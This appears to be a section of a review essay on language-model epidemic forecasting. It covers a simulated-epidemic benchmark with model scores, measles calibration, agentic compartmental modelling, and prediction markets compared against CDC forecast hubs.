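*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on epidemics in four simulated populations of 5,000 people. R0 was about 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 or 3.9, people were infectious for ten days on average, and recovery gave permanent immunity. Each model received a short report with these facts, the total number of infections up to day 20 and the number of people infectious that day. It then forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 and by day 60, giving five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. Other prompts added one sentence saying that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive, on day 21, a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection per exposure by 95%.

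The added sentence changes S but not the case history, so a forecaster that only extends the curve can't use it. In the population with an R0 of 1.8, 431 people had caught the disease by day 20, and 327 of them were still infectious, so S was 0.91 and Re was 1.64. The table shows new infections after day 20.

| Population with R0 = 1.8 | By day 40 | By day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Day-20 growth rate continues | 2,200 | 10,200 |
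| SIR equations, solved from the day-20 figures | 1,480 | 2,680 |
| Simulator, median | 1,669 | 2,824 |
| Simulator, 25% vaccinated | 863 | 1,383 |
| Simulator, 50% vaccinated | 388 | 494 |
| Simulator, 90% vaccinated | 55 | 55 |

Extending the growth rate to day 60 gives twice as many infections as there are people. The SIR calculation is 11% too low at day 40 and 5% too low at day 60. Vaccinating half the population lowers Re to 0.86, so the epidemic shrinks from then on.

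Lee and colleagues ran the simulator 1,000 times from day 20 to get the range of true outcomes. They scored each forecast percentile with the same lopsided penalty that trains Mantis, then subtracted the penalty the simulator's percentiles would receive. They divided the result by 200 people for day 40 and by 300 for day 60. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 at day 40 means an excess error of 200 people.

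| Forecaster | Score without vaccination | Score with vaccination | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1,727 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.24 | 0.24 (21 of 24 questions) | 18,044 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 342 |
| Claude Fable | 0.27 | 0.51 | 424 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1,168 |
| o3 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 2,112 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 1,262 |
| SIR calculation | 0.41 | not tested | – |
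| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Typical outcome in the other populations | 1.68 | 2.86 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.36 | 1.01 | 0 |

Only the seven models at the top of the table beat the SIR calculation, which was fairly easy to beat because it gives the same number for all five percentiles and so makes no allowance for chance. More capable models generally did better. The rank correlation between accuracy and a general index of model capability was 0.75 without vaccination and 0.67 with it. GPT-5.4 Nano was an exception, since it is in the middle of the capability range but had the best score without vaccination and a worse than average score with it. Each model answered only eight questions without vaccination and 24 with it, so small differences in rank mean little.

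All 23 models with a full set of answers to the vaccination questions beat the baseline, which ignores the vaccine. Of these, 22 also did better than they would have by repeating the forecasts they made without vaccination, so lowering their forecasts made them more accurate. There is no SIR forecast for the vaccinated populations, so it is unclear how many models would have beaten the SIR model there too.

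Lee and colleagues held the models back by requesting the lowest level of reasoning that each one supports. Eight models returned no reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer, and none of them beat the SIR calculation. In an earlier run at the default settings, the average score on the vaccination questions was 0.47, which is better than the 0.65 at the lowest level. Lee and colleagues scored both runs against an older set of simulated outcomes and caution that the runs may differ in more than reasoning.

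The simulator also had information that the models lacked, because each repeat run started from the complete hidden state on day 20, including the contact network and when each infectious person would recover. Nobody could work this out from the report, so a score of 0 may be unattainable. The missing information does not explain why 17 models scored worse than the SIR calculation, which used only numbers printed in the report.

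The task was also much easier than real forecasting in one respect. Everyone was susceptible before the outbreak and the report counted every infection, so a model could find S, the number still susceptible, by subtracting 431 from 5,000. The test measures whether a model can calculate from a known S, so it doesn't address the problem of the two populations with identical case curves, one of them already half immune.

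### Measles forecasts that were too low

Lee and colleagues also gave 28 language models weekly measles counts from US states, covering 1,339 seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. The prompts contained only numbers and did not name the disease. If a forecaster's percentiles are accurate, outcomes exceed its 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 60% of the time two weeks ahead, 81% at eight weeks and 82% at 20 weeks. At 20 weeks, the rate was above 25% for every model.

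Much of this underprediction could come from how the researchers chose the data. They kept only seasons with sufficiently large outbreaks and used their knowledge of the whole season to place the forecast dates before the peak. A forecaster without that knowledge would sensibly allow for an outbreak that fades early. But the models also forecast too low in a simulated strategy game, where 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 150 turns ahead. Naming measles in the prompt did not help. On a smaller set of matching forecasts, the share of outcomes above the 75th percentile at 20 weeks was 92% with the name and 86% without it.

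These language models predicted that growth would be too small or end too soon, whereas the renewal model overshot. The result concerns only calibration, and Lee and colleagues do not compare the models' accuracy on measles with that of a simple statistical forecast.

### Variant and vaccination text as input

The language model that Lu and colleagues tested on COVID-19 admissions follows the design of PandemicLLM. According to *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025), PandemicLLM turns policy descriptions, genome surveillance and case series into prompts. Other systems don't use this sort of text. *EpiLLM* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model to predict the next values of a series from case and travel data, which makes it an ordinary data-driven forecaster with a different kind of network.

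Besides recording its past errors, Lu and colleagues' most accurate version condensed them into written rules. One rule applied to the Florida forecast of June 2022 that the model otherwise got wrong:

- if the variant description includes the word "emerging",
- and at least two of the last five weeks were stable,
- and less than 75% of people are vaccinated,
- then forecast a moderate increase.

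The rule had been right in 71% of the 14 weeks in which it applied. Together with examples from other places, including neighbouring Georgia, where admissions had just risen, it changed Florida's forecast from stable to a moderate increase, which was correct. The rule is a crude substitute for modelling immune escape. It doesn't account for how much immunity the variant evades or how many people have already had the virus, so it can predict that admissions will rise but not how far or when they will peak.

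It is also unclear how much the text contributed, because Lu and colleagues tested versions without parts of the memory but not one without the variant or vaccination descriptions. Their comparison with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub is weak evidence too. The hub's ensemble chose the right one of five trend categories only 33% of the time, and 14% during BA.5, which is worse than guessing. This may be because of how Lu and colleagues converted its forecasts. They sorted the ensemble's 23 quantiles into the five categories and took the most common one. When a forecast is uncertain, many quantiles fall into the two open-ended categories for large rises and falls, even if the median forecast is stable.

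### Language models that write or run the equations

Language models can also build compartmental models. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that derives, codes and simulates epidemic models on contact networks, and *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (2026) connects Claude Code, a coding agent, to an epidemic modelling package. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) reports that simple prompts often produced models with inconsistent structures, so its agent first draws the compartments and flows as a graph that other agents can check before anyone runs the model. These systems automate a modeller's work, but that does not by itself make the forecasts accurate.

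*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tests forecasts. Each week, a language model receives the state of the epidemic, the policies in force and pre-pandemic survey data on contacts, and estimates how often each age group meets the others. An age-structured transmission model uses these estimates to simulate the following week. The transmission model still tracks how many people are susceptible, while the language model adds changes in contact, which early SIR projections left out. In rolling four-week forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in France, this combination beat a model driven by mobility data and several statistical methods. The forecasts did not use later policy changes, but the language models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini) all date from after the main waves, so their training text may have described how people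 in France behaved.

A language model can also search for the best forecasting program of any type. The system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reproduced models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, recombined them and tested the results. The hub's strongest members included autoregressions, machine-learning models and a renewal model. Fourteen of the system's programs beat the hub's ensemble, and ten of these were recombinations. However, the evaluation covered only three forecast dates, and when many candidates are tested, some will do well by luck.

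Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, removed most of that doubt by forecasting in real time, before anyone knew the outcomes. During the 2025–26 US season, their system wrote its own models for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. An ensemble of these models consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' ensembles. Because the forecasts were made in real time, this is the best evidence so far that a language model can do the work of a forecasting team. It is weaker evidence about immunity, because S matters little over the few weeks that hub forecasts cover.

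### Prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Traders can use any information, including genome data, news and published forecasts. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) uses prices from the site Polymarket to check whether this helps.

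Traders in the influenza contracts bet on which range the season's cumulative US hospitalisation rate would fall in by a given week. Dudley and Magdaleno compared 16 of these markets, from January to May 2026, with the forecasts that teams sent to CDC's FluSight. The markets ranked at about the 17th percentile of FluSight models, although a figure caption in the paper gives the 14th percentile on one score and the 23rd on another. The FluSight ensemble did better than the markets on every score.

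Because a poor forecast can still improve an ensemble, Dudley and Magdaleno also looked for the best mix of the two. On two of three scores, the best mix gave the markets no weight. On the third, it gave them 18% and improved the score by 0.6%. They chose each weight using the same 16 markets they scored, which should have favoured a mix, so this is fairly strong evidence that the markets added little.

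Traders in the measles contracts bet on whether US cases would reach various totals by the end of a month. No forecast hub covers measles, so the contracts were compared with an ARIMA model fitted only to past counts. From January to April 2026, ARIMA did better in every month and on every score. Its logarithmic score was about 34% better.

Some prices were clearly wrong. A cumulative total cannot fall, yet in the first influenza market traders put 7.8% of the probability on values below the total already reported. That share was about 1% by the fifth week of the year but never reached zero. Few people were trading, and $15,000–25,000 changed hands in an average week, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 US election.

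Dudley and Magdaleno argue that their method favoured the markets because it averaged prices over each market's whole life, including late prices based on newer data. But the average also includes the earliest prices, some of which traders may have set with less data than the FluSight teams had. The study covers one site, two diseases and one season. It also can't show whether traders understand immunity, because a cumulative total a week or a month ahead depends mostly on cases that have already happened.

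Metaculus is a site where people post probabilities without betting money. Its *Respiratory Outlook Update November 2025* (2025) reports that forecasters raised the chance of a high-severity season from 21% to 28% in a month because of mutations in the H3N2 influenza strain. They did not raise it further because evidence was limited and people had some residual immunity. Their influenza estimates were stable in the *Respiratory Outlook Update December 2025* (2025). The *Respiratory Outlook Update January 2026* (2026) describes a significant increase in their estimates of hospitalisations. They identified the right risk early, but made most of the change in their estimates after cases had already risen rapidly.

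### Is a language model still a data-driven forecaster?

A language model is data-driven by design if the term means that a model contains no transmission equations, since no part of the network is designed to track the number of susceptible people. But it can write out the equations, work through them or run them as code, and its forecast may then follow them closely. The type of network is therefore a poor guide to how a forecast will behave when immunity changes.

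A more useful test is to change S while keeping past cases the same. An autoregression on case counts gives the same forecast, while a compartmental model gives a different one, as did nearly all the language models given Lee and colleagues' vaccination questions. When a system writes software, the test applies to the program it writes. An ARIMA model is data-driven whether a person or a language model coded it, and the French system is a hybrid because its forecasts come from equations with learned contact rates.

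A language model that can run an SIR calculation still needs the starting value of S, so it could not use case counts alone to distinguish the two populations with identical case curves. It would have to find an antibody survey or vaccination record that separates them. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an agent that moves in this direction by weighing written evidence before choosing from a set of forecasting models. In its case study, the agent forecast a rise in cyclosporiasis before the official outbreak notice. People catch cyclosporiasis mainly from contaminated food, not from each other, so the example does not test whether the agent can estimate how many people are still susceptible.
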